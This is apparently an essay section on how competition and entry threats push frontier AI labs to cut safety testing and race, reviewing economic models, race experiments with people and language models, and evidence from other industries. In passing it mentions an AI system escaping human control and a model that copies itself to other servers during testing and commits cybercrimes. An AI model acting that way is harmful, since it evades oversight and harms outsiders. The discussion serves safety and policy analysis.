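Customers care about reliability because they suffer when a model fails. But if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the victims may never have bought anything from the lab, so they can't switch to a safer product or pay the lab to test for longer. Trout therefore expects liability to matter most for accidents that hurt people other than customers.

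A threatened lab may first cut the tests that protect outsiders. Suppose it has to test for two dangers one after the other, each with a 5% chance of causing an incident. One would hurt customers and cost the lab $3 billion. The other would hurt outsiders and cost the lab $1 billion, because it wouldn't have to pay for most of the harm. Tests reduce each risk at the same rate as in the first example.

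| | Weeks testing for harm to customers | Weeks testing for harm to outsiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delay costs $10 million a week (no threat) | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Delay costs $30 million a week (threat) | 0.9 | 0 |

The secure lab spends most of its testing time on protecting customers, and the threatened lab doesn't test for harm to outsiders at all. So even if customers' demands keep a lab from cutting its total testing time much, they don't ensure that it tests for the dangers that matter most to everyone else.

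The distinction between harm to customers and harm to outsiders is less clear for the largest disasters, which could hurt both. If a disaster could destroy every lab's profits, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each lab would also have a stake in how carefully its rivals worked.

Longer testing before release doesn't prevent every kind of harm to outsiders. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The lab would need to contain such a model while testing it.

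Some dangers remain even after thorough testing, because a model that can find security holes for a company can also find them for an attacker. A lab can then give the model to defenders before releasing it to everyone. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) find in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the best length of this head start depends on how much it protects defenders and how much the delay hurts the lab. The lab may have already finished its tests by then, so this is a choice about release timing.

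A challenger can make the defenders' head start less useful as well as more expensive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that defenders are ready before the head start ends and before attackers get a similar model elsewhere. If defenders need ten weeks on average and the lab gives them eight, they have a 55% chance of finishing in time when attackers have no other source. That chance falls to 30% if attackers find a substitute after five weeks on average, and to 9% if they find one after a week on average. As substitutes arrive faster, the best head start shrinks towards zero, even for a lab that cares about the victims.

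## Races in which every lab shares the risk of catastrophe

In the testing examples, a lab that released a dangerous model bore the losses from its own mistake. But if an AI system escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic, the disaster could put every other lab out of business too, however carefully they had worked. This is a shared risk, meaning a danger that one lab creates by moving fast and that would also destroy the other labs' profits.

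A shared risk changes a lab's incentives in two ways. A lab that slows down also protects its rivals' profits, but it earns nothing for doing so. A lab that drops out of the race is still exposed to disaster if the others carry on. In the model by Choi and colleagues, by contrast, a firm that waits can gain the whole market when its rival's system fails.

### An early model of the race

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of AI developers who cut safety to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a version in which each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build a very powerful AI system without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the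 highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its system causes no disaster.

How far a team will cut its precautions depends on its "enmity", e, which measures how much worse a rival's safe victory is for the team than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only with a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower leaves the leader alone if losing is worth at least as much, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

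s = Δ / e (or 1, if this is smaller).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. If the lead falls to zero, so does the safety level. The follower never wins while the leader has a lead, but the leader still cuts its precautions to deter the follower from trying, so the threat alone raises the risk of disaster.

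Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the average gap between the top two teams. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and the enmity between teams is 1, the average risk of catastrophe is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The model also implies, oddly, that knowing about capabilities raises the risk. If no team knew any team's capability, even its own, the risk under the same assumptions would be 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that learning about its own progress would make a lab less careful. A lab's leaders might invest far more in safety once they believed their work was close to endangering everyone.

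In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward another's restraint. The model also does not specify where the resources for speed and safety come from.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms divide the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

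A simpler contest with invented rules shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its system is safe is the share of its own resources that it spends on safety. A firm gets nothing if it loses or if its system causes a disaster. Two equal firms would then each spend 33% of their resources on speed, three would spend 40%, and five would spend 44%. If one of two firms spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%, because its own spending is already half of the total. With five firms, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.8%.

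Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

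Suppose three firms are racing, each equally likely to win, with a 60% risk of disaster. The winner earns 90 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 60. Each firm expects to gain 12 from its chance of winning and lose 36 from disaster, for a total of −24. If one firm quits, the other two still race, and the risk falls only to 55%. The firm that quit can no longer win, so it expects −33. Each firm would be better off if all three stopped, but none gains by stopping alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose money.

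The result about a fixed pool of resources applies better to some kinds of entry than others. Researchers who leave a leading lab and rent chips that it would otherwise have used divide the existing pool, whereas SpaceXAI adds to the pool by bringing its own chips. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. The extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, because those firms spend part of them on safety, and more dangerous when there are many.

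### When a lab will accept another month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons a lab won't wait. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling AI when it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

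A catastrophe at any lab ends every lab's business. If no catastrophe occurs, each of the N labs has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize of Π for commercial leadership. A lab that finishes the period earlier is more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ.

Let V be the amount by which the total hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer. (For small values, the hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe.) A lab that waits alone lowers the hazard by only V/N, because the other labs' research is as dangerous as before. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. So it accepts the delay only if

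V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). Multiplying by N and separating the terms gives Gan's "hurdle":

V ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

In Gan's main case there are three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times B. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The lab expects 2B in total, so this costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff, and discounting costs another 0.25%. But the lab affects only a third of the hazard, so V has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%:

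| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Three labs, % per month |
|---|---|---:|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard the lab doesn't count | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

If a common rule delays all the labs by a month, none of them falls behind the others, and together they take the whole hazard into account. They gain from the delay whenever V is above 0.25%.

A new lab raises the hurdle because it is one more rival to take the prize from and because each lab now affects a smaller part of the hazard. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan calculates how each case would turn out:

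| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

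Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that three labs race at that speed. The row for three racing labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows depend on it, so these numbers are not forecasts.

The estimated importance of the contest for the prize also depends on whether it is removed first or second, and on how risky racing is. If racing carries a 75% risk, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each lab count all of its own hazard closes only 39% of the gap, because the contest and the uncounted hazard magnify each other. The average of these two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk.

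The advantage of waiting depends on the assumption that labs learn to make AI safer over time. If they learned nothing, V would be negative, and labs would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule, because delay would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems. Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff period. This omission makes it easier for the labs to accept 69 months with almost no capability research.

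Adding labs doesn't always make each lab go faster. In the main version, Gan holds the total hazard constant at a given speed, so each lab's research becomes less dangerous as labs join. In another version, the danger of each lab's research doesn't depend on the number of labs, and the hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each lab has less reason to hurry because its chance of winning the prize is so small, and its research share can fall. Total risk still rises in Gan's examples because more labs are doing dangerous work.

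### When two labs can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it, so the labs can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two labs change speed at any time. Each lab's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a lab at full speed. A disaster that ends both labs' profits can happen only when the more capable lab exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

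In a hypothetical example of how the labs choose, a year of full-speed progress raises a lab's profit by 10%, and a year of progress by its rival lowers that profit by 6%. Safety advances at half the labs' top speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever a lab's progress is ahead of safety.

- If the risk is below 2% a year, the labs race. Racing together increases their profits by 4% a year, while keeping pace with safety increases them by 2%, so the extra growth is worth more than the risk.
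- If the risk is between 2% and 5%, the labs may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If the risk is above 5%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even if its rival always raced, a lab that kept pace with safety would give up only 5% of profit growth a year, so it would gain by slowing down for a while.

In the middle range, both labs would earn more if both paced, but one lab can't bring this about by slowing down alone. In an example from the paper, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

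When the labs do hold back, the lagging lab races to catch up. The leader, sometimes after extending its lead for a while, stops and waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both labs wait for safety knowledge to reach their level and then advance with it. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and wouldn't remove the danger soon enough.

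A leader with a follower close behind may therefore slow down, even though the fear of being overtaken should make it speed up. With the profits in this example, a lab that would keep pace with safety on its own never races because of a rival. A lone lab would gain 5% in extra profit growth by racing, so it too would race if the risk of catastrophe were below 5%. If the risk were between 2% and 5%, having a rival could lead it to go slower.

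That result depends on how the labs earn their profits. In the example, a year's progress raises a lab's profit by 10% no matter how capable its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also allows progress to be worth more when a rival is close. In the paper's model, a lab that stops can't start again, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it.

Suppose two labs divide a fixed market, and each year's lead multiplies the ratio of their shares by about 1.5. The yearly risk of disaster rises by two percentage points with each year of progress. If its rival stayed at the starting point, a lab would have about 81% of the market after 3.7 years of progress and would stop there because it had little left to win. A lab level with its rival could still raise its profit at a rate of 20% a year by pulling ahead. Under the paper's formulas, the more advanced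 lab stops somewhere between 3.7 and ten years of progress. A close rival can therefore lead it to accept a much higher risk of disaster when the two compete for a fixed group of customers.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

The labs in these examples see each other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers labs that learn about a rival's model only when the rival deploys it. In that case, a lab can agree to hold back but race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices.

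With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12%, the paper's formula implies that if the risk beyond safety is 2.1% a year, the labs can sustain restraint only if the delay between building and deploying a model is at most about four months. If the risk is 3%, they can tolerate a delay of nearly four years, because a secret race would endanger the cheating lab's own profits more. They can sustain restraint with any delay if the risk is above 5%, but if it is below 2% they cannot, however short the delay. An outside evaluator who worked inside the labs and reported on their progress would in effect shorten the delay.

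*Racing to Ruin* models two labs that may both keep racing until disaster is certain if news that one has stopped takes too long to reach the other. If news travels faster, they eventually stop, but they go somewhat too far because each would like to stop second. They also need to trust each other, because if each thinks its rival is likely to be the kind of lab that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because a lab loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

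Armstrong and his co-authors found that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it usually makes restraint easier. The difference comes mainly from whether labs can react. If a lab chooses its precautions only once, learning that a rival is close can tempt it to cut them. If the race continues, a lab with the same knowledge can hold back while its rival does and speed up if the rival cheats. AI labs race for years and can change their plans, so the second assumption is closer to their situation. There may be an exception near the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that checks on research slow the race during development but make it less stable when a lab is close to breaking away from the rest.

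### From active labs to possible entrants

None of these models includes a firm deciding whether to enter. They vary the number of labs already racing, so a result about three labs instead of two doesn't directly measure the effect of a third that might join. Applying the models to a threat of entry requires assuming that the leader chooses its speed before knowing whether a challenger will come, and that the challenger can get close enough to compete for the prize.

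Gan's payoffs show how this might work. Suppose a leader is alone, and its own research is equally dangerous whether or not anyone enters. If a challenger did enter, it would be level with the leader. With the same prize, discount rate and value of a head start as before, the leader would need the following reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay:

| Chance that the challenger enters | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay |
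|---|---:|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.40% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2.5% |

The possibility of entry can make the leader hurry before any challenger exists. In Gan's calibration, a secure leader's research would create a risk of about 6%, while a leader that needed a reduction of 2.5% would create a risk of just under a third. The calculation excludes the added risk from the challenger's own research.

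A challenger that would start far behind has much less effect, because a month's delay by the leader would hardly change who won. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader might be willing to wait for one such challenger to catch up. It would have less reason to wait if it expected others to follow, since it could lose its lead again each time.

### Fewer labs or a common rule

If extra labs increase the risk, whether keeping entrants out makes everyone safer depends on how the leader does it. If the leader keeps them out by inventing sooner, as in the auction models, it creates the danger that having fewer labs was supposed to reduce. Mergers, licences or limits on chips could keep the number of labs down without requiring the leader to hurry.

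In Gan's examples, having fewer labs lowers the risk of catastrophe less than a common rule does. Going from three racing labs to two lengthens the takeoff period by about ten months and lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. With three labs under the common rule, the risk is 6%. Two labs still compete for the prize, so each will delay a month only if that cuts the hazard by at least 5.0%, which is 20 times the threshold under the rule. A rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months lowers the risk only to 47%, so a modest rule does about as well as removing one lab. Both help mainly by giving safety research more time.

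A single lab with no possible challenger would choose the same speed as the common rule sets, because it would have nobody to beat and bear the industry's whole loss. The calculation for a possible entrant suggests that the lab would lose much of this caution if it expected competition. Consolidation therefore brings its full benefit only if it removes future challengers as well as present ones.

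The rule would similarly lose much of its value if it bound today's leaders but not an entrant or a lab in another country. If two labs obey it and a third ignores it and spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, Gan's formula gives a risk of about 40%.

One lab that slows down alone reduces the risk even less. If it adopts the rule's pace while two rivals remain free of the rule, the rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which achieves 27% of the rule's reduction. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since rivals in their model slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times B and speed up if it is worth less.

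Requiring more safety work without capping speed also has a limited effect. If every lab in Gan's model spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the labs respond to the lower danger by spending 75% of their computing power on capability research. The White House Accord that several labs signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race.

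Gan finds that publishing every capability result immediately would work as well as the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger, so each would take the full hazard into account. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, which brings back part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published results.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation, rules on resources, commitments to caution and a cautious public AI project can each help in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the rest enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The drawback is that the remaining labs would have more market power. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

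A common rule would harm customers less than a merger, because the labs could still compete on price and service. But labs that meet to agree on research speed could also agree on prices. Gan wants competition authorities to treat agreements on research speed differently from agreements on prices, and doesn't claim that exempting the labs from competition law would be harmless.

### Experiments with people and language models

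The theories predict that competition will make labs take risks, but there is little direct evidence that people behave this way in a technology race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100.

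A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything if the maximum was 60%. The other player lost nothing when this happened, so the experiment tests the pressure to take risks in a race but not the effect of sharing a risk.

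The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made after the first round. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, and the result was statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

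The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The effect of position was just significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Both figures apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply that being further ahead slightly raised the chance of choosing Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

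If the effect of position is real, it is better evidence that challengers cut corners to catch up than that leaders cut them to stay ahead. The response to an opponent's last move is more relevant to a leading lab, since it suggests that a leader may take more risks after seeing a challenger do so. But both players were in the race from the start, so the experiment couldn't show how a leader responds to a rival that hasn't entered yet.

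Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) repeated the game with language models and extended it to races with up to five players. They tested seven models and found no common strategy. Some models chose Unsafe equally often but responded quite differently to their opponents and to being behind. Adding players didn't steadily raise or lower how often models chose Unsafe, so the results don't support the prediction that each competitor is less careful when there are more of them.

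They are also poor evidence against it. Many models could recall the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Some changed their choices when the researchers renamed the possible answers without changing the game. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

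## Evidence from other industries on threatened incumbents

Economists have studied how incumbents in many industries responded to challengers, but most studies look at rivals that had already entered the market. The threat of entry is harder to measure, because if an incumbent scares a challenger off, the records show no entry. Yang Pan, Peng Huang and Anandasivam Gopal, in *Storm Clouds on the Horizon?* (2019), attribute the shortage of empirical work on this threat mainly to the lack of a reasonable measure.

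### When a city could start its own cable company

American cable television is an unusually clear example of the threat of entry. From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, cable companies spent billions of dollars converting their networks from one-way to two-way transmission. Some of them served cities that owned an electric utility. These cities could build a rival network more easily than others because they already had poles, customers and a billing system.

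In *Fighting City Hall* (2012), Robert Seamans compared over 3,000 cable systems and found that companies upgraded faster where a city might enter the market. They responded more to possible entry by a city than by a private firm. In an earlier working paper, *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable Tv Markets*, Seamans reported that they upgraded 20% faster on average if the city owned an electric utility, which would shorten a five-year upgrade to about four years.

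Cities with their own utilities might differ from other cities in ways that also encourage upgrades. But the effect disappeared when a state passed a law restricting the city's entry. Such a law reduces the threat without changing residents' incomes or interest in technology, so the disappearance is good evidence that the threat caused the faster upgrades.

The threatened companies were then slower to launch the products that the upgrades made possible. Seamans takes this as a sign that they upgraded for strategic reasons, not just to serve customers sooner. A company with a two-way network could respond quickly if the city entered, and the city had less to gain from entering.

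In the same way, a threat could speed up a leading AI lab's research without bringing its releases forward. The comparison is limited, though, because cable companies installed equipment that already existed, while a lab has to invent its next model. A city could also decide to stay out of the cable market, whereas the leading lab's main challengers have already spent billions on chips.

Etro's theory predicts that leaders do more research than their challengers when leaders move first and entry is free. Etro, Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft tested this in 2014 with a survey of German manufacturers, in which the firms themselves reported the threat of entry. Where firms faced a threat, the average firm invested less in research, but leaders invested more. This fits the claim about leading labs well, but managers who plan a lot of research may also pay more attention to possible rivals,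 and it is hard to separate the two explanations with a survey.

Pan and his co-authors tried to measure the threat without asking managers. They compared the product descriptions in American technology companies' annual reports with start-ups' descriptions of their businesses. According to the business school where the research originated (Maryland Smith, 2019), the start-ups had just received their first round of venture capital, and many were still years from selling anything. Companies that faced a greater threat by this measure were more likely to lay off workers or go bankrupt later, so the measure probably reflects a real danger. It would work less well for frontier AI, where the main challengers are a few well-known companies.

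Bao and Eeckhout (2023) make the much broader claim that large American firms overinvest in innovation to keep other firms out, and that this "killer innovation" has been pervasive since the 2000s. They estimate the resulting efficiency loss at more than 15% of total output in 2019. These results come from a preliminary model of the whole economy, so they are weaker evidence of how an individual incumbent reacts to a threat than the cable study is.

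The cable companies' later experience also shows that an incumbent can respond in more than one way once a rival arrives. Satellite television entered in 1994 with more channels and a clearer picture. A cable company could compete by improving its service, or it could cut both price and quality and leave the most demanding customers to satellite. Chu (2008) therefore models price and quality together in *The Effect of Satellite Entry on Product Quality for Cable Television*. A leading AI lab could likewise give up some of its most demanding customers and concentrate on cheaper models.

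### Distance from the frontier

Whether an incumbent tries to stay ahead of a challenger depends on whether it has a realistic chance of succeeding. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007) tested this idea on British manufacturing in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*. Using data from 1987 to 1993 on 5,161 establishments in 180 industries, they examined how an establishment's productivity changed after foreign companies opened new factories in its industry.

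They treated American industries as the technological frontier and measured how far each British industry lagged behind in output per worker. The table shows the effect of a typical increase in foreign entry, in which new foreign factories employ an extra half a percent of the industry's workers.

| British industry's position | Change in incumbents' yearly productivity growth (percentage points) |
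|---|---:|
| Close to the frontier (10th percentile of distance) | +2.0 |
| Median distance | +0.7 |
| Far from the frontier (90th percentile) | −0.6 |

These effects are large, since the incumbents' productivity grew by only about 1% a year on average. By the study's estimates, the effect changes from positive to negative when the American industry is roughly 40% to 50% more productive than the British one.

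Aghion and colleagues attribute the pattern to incumbents' chances of surviving entry. A firm near the frontier can keep its business by innovating, so the threat of entry gives it a reason to do so. A firm far behind expects to lose to the entrant even if it innovates, so the threat makes research less worthwhile.

Foreign companies may avoid building factories in industries where the incumbents are about to improve. To deal with this, the researchers used reforms that made entry easier in some industries than in others, including the European single market programme, British privatizations and decisions by the competition authority. The estimated pattern was stronger when they used these reforms. Privatization could also affect incumbents in ways other than by making entry easier, but the result is similar when the researchers use only the European reforms.

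Productivity might also rise because incumbents copy the newcomers, but copying alone would not explain a rise in patenting. The researchers therefore counted the American patents of 174 companies listed in London and found the same pattern. For an industry level with its American counterpart, the estimates imply that the same half-point increase in entry raises patenting by about 29%.

The study uses actual entry as a proxy for the threat of entry. In industries far from the frontier, the two are nearly the same, because in the researchers' theory an entrant there always wins. Near the frontier, a successful incumbent may keep challengers out, and the data then show no entry. The study could therefore miss some cases where the threat had the greatest effect.

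New British-owned factories had no measurable effect on incumbents. These factories were about a tenth the size of the new foreign-owned ones, and few used technology good enough to threaten an established firm. By the same logic, a start-up with little computing power would not make a leading AI lab hurry.

A leading lab meets this condition better than any other lab because it is, by definition, at or near the frontier. The British results were also stronger among establishments more likely to lead their industries. But a British factory close to the American level could often improve by adopting existing technology, while a lab at the frontier has to discover the next improvement, which may be harder to speed up. A lab also usually survives being overtaken, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have many times, so it has less to lose from entry than a factory that might close.

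### Sales lost to the incumbent's own new product

The replacement effect and preemption push an incumbent in opposite directions, so a study that measures only the outcome can't show how strong each one is. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) separates the two for hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998, when computer makers switched from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives.

Incumbents in this industry were slow to change. Over several such transitions, only about half of the firms that made the old drives went on to make the new ones, and those that did started about two years later than entrants. Many of the others left the market as demand for the old drives disappeared.

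Igami built a model in which firms choose each year whether to stay, leave or adopt the new drives, and fitted it to the firms' actual choices. In an earlier draft, Igami (2013) removed one incentive at a time from the model and measured how far incumbents lagged behind entrants. In the estimated model, the share of firms that had adopted the new drives was about 10 percentage points higher among entrants than among incumbents, averaged over the first half of the period.

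| Version of the model | Incumbents' lag behind entrants (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the effect on their old drives' sales | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same to adopt | 51.7 |

Without preemption, incumbents would have fallen 59% further behind, which directly supports the idea that incumbents hurry because of what rivals might do. But losing sales of their old products held them back by almost as much. The published version attributes at least 57% of the gap to these lost sales.

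The third row doesn't isolate the threat of entry, because Igami removes incumbents' motive to get ahead of each other along with their motive to get ahead of newcomers. The table also measures the gap between two groups, so it doesn't show how many months preemption saved an incumbent. The data include actual and potential entrants, but the strength of the threat comes from the model.

The incentive to preempt rivals could also disappear quickly. In the estimated model, an incumbent's yearly chance of adopting the new drives rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and one more would have earned too little to justify adopting them. AI labs that miss a chance to lead seem less likely to give up than these incumbents were, because the next generation of models arrives within months.

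Lost sales of old products probably restrain a leading lab less than they did the drive makers. A drive maker had to build new production lines and could keep selling its old drives for years. A lab can run a new model on the same chips, and an old model soon loses its value whether or not the lab replaces it. If the replacement effect is therefore weaker in AI, preemption should affect the leader's pace more than it did in disk drives.

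The last row of the table shows another difference. Igami estimates that adopting the new drives cost an incumbent less than half of what it cost an entrant, although the entrant's figure includes the cost of getting into the business. Without that advantage, very few incumbents would have adopted them. A leading lab has experienced researchers and a large customer base, but a challenger that runs its own data centres also already has some of what it needs.

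### Products that customers keep

The most direct evidence against the claim comes from computer processors. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studied the two firms that sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. It used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 to estimate a model of how the firms set prices and invested and of when customers upgraded, then calculated what Intel would have done if AMD had never existed.

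| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Quality steps gained per quarter by the best processor | 0.599 | 0.624 |

Without AMD, Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two firms spent together. The best processor would have improved only 4.2% faster, or about one extra step every ten years. Spending rises much more than quality because each extra dollar of research adds less than the last. Customers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50% higher.

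Intel would have had a reason to innovate even without AMD, because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel had to persuade people that a new processor was worth buying. Competition from AMD reduced Intel's reward for innovating, because Intel could have charged more for each improvement as a monopolist.

The study concerns actual rivalry, and the version without AMD has no other firm waiting to enter. It therefore compares a leader that has a rival with a completely secure one. The comparison depends on the model, since nobody has observed Intel without AMD. Goettler and Gordon also show that the answer can reverse:

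- If new customers arrived fast enough, a monopolist would depend less on upgrades and two firms would innovate faster.
- Two firms would also innovate faster if customers cared more about quality and less about price.
- If each firm learned less from its rival's improvements, competition could have the same effect. At 40% of the estimated amount of learning, two equal firms would innovate 11.2% faster than a monopolist. If they learned nothing from each other, the weaker firm would eventually give up, and the leader would slow down.

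AI customers mostly rent models, paying by the token or by the month, so a monopolist lab could keep collecting revenue without improving anything. Intel couldn't, because its customers owned processors that kept working. Goettler and Gordon find that, in a version of their economic model where products don't last, a leader innovates faster when customers see the rivals' products as closer substitutes. Competition is therefore more likely to speed up the leader in AI than in processors.

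Durability is only part of the explanation. When the researchers let processors lose quality with age, innovation fell faster with two firms than with one. If a customer expects to replace a product soon, being slightly better than a rival is worth less. Downloadable open models are somewhat like old processors, because people who have one can keep using it without paying its developer again.

The other conditions are mixed. Many business customers will pay for quality, as the swing towards OpenAI after GPT-6 suggests, but developers on platforms such as Vercel send much of their work to cheaper open models. The market grew very quickly in 2025, but growth in business spending had slowed by October 2026. Labs also learn a lot from each other through distillation, published research and hiring. In the processor model, that much learning can weaken the leader's reason to innovate, even though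 it keeps the follower competitive.

### Finishing first with worse work

The studies of cable, factories, disk drives and processors measure speed, but they don't show what firms gave up to go faster. Structural biology provides better evidence on that, although its researchers compete for credit instead of profit. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and publish them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of how well each shape fits the experimental data. A team that publishes second gets less recognition, so every extra week spent improving the work risks another team publishing first.

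Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this archive in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated how important each project looked from information available before the work was complete. Projects that looked more important attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and with lower-quality results.

To test whether quality was lower only because important proteins are harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first. These researchers rushed important projects less, which supports the explanation that the fear of losing the race lowered quality.

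Of these studies, this one is the closest parallel to how long a lab spends on safety testing. A biologist decides when a result is good enough to publish, much as a lab decides when a model is safe enough to release. Teams often don't know exactly who else is working on the same protein, so they respond partly to the threat of competition, not only to rivals they can see. But the study covers many teams, none of them an established leader, and a poor protein structure rarely harms outsiders the way a dangerous AI model could.

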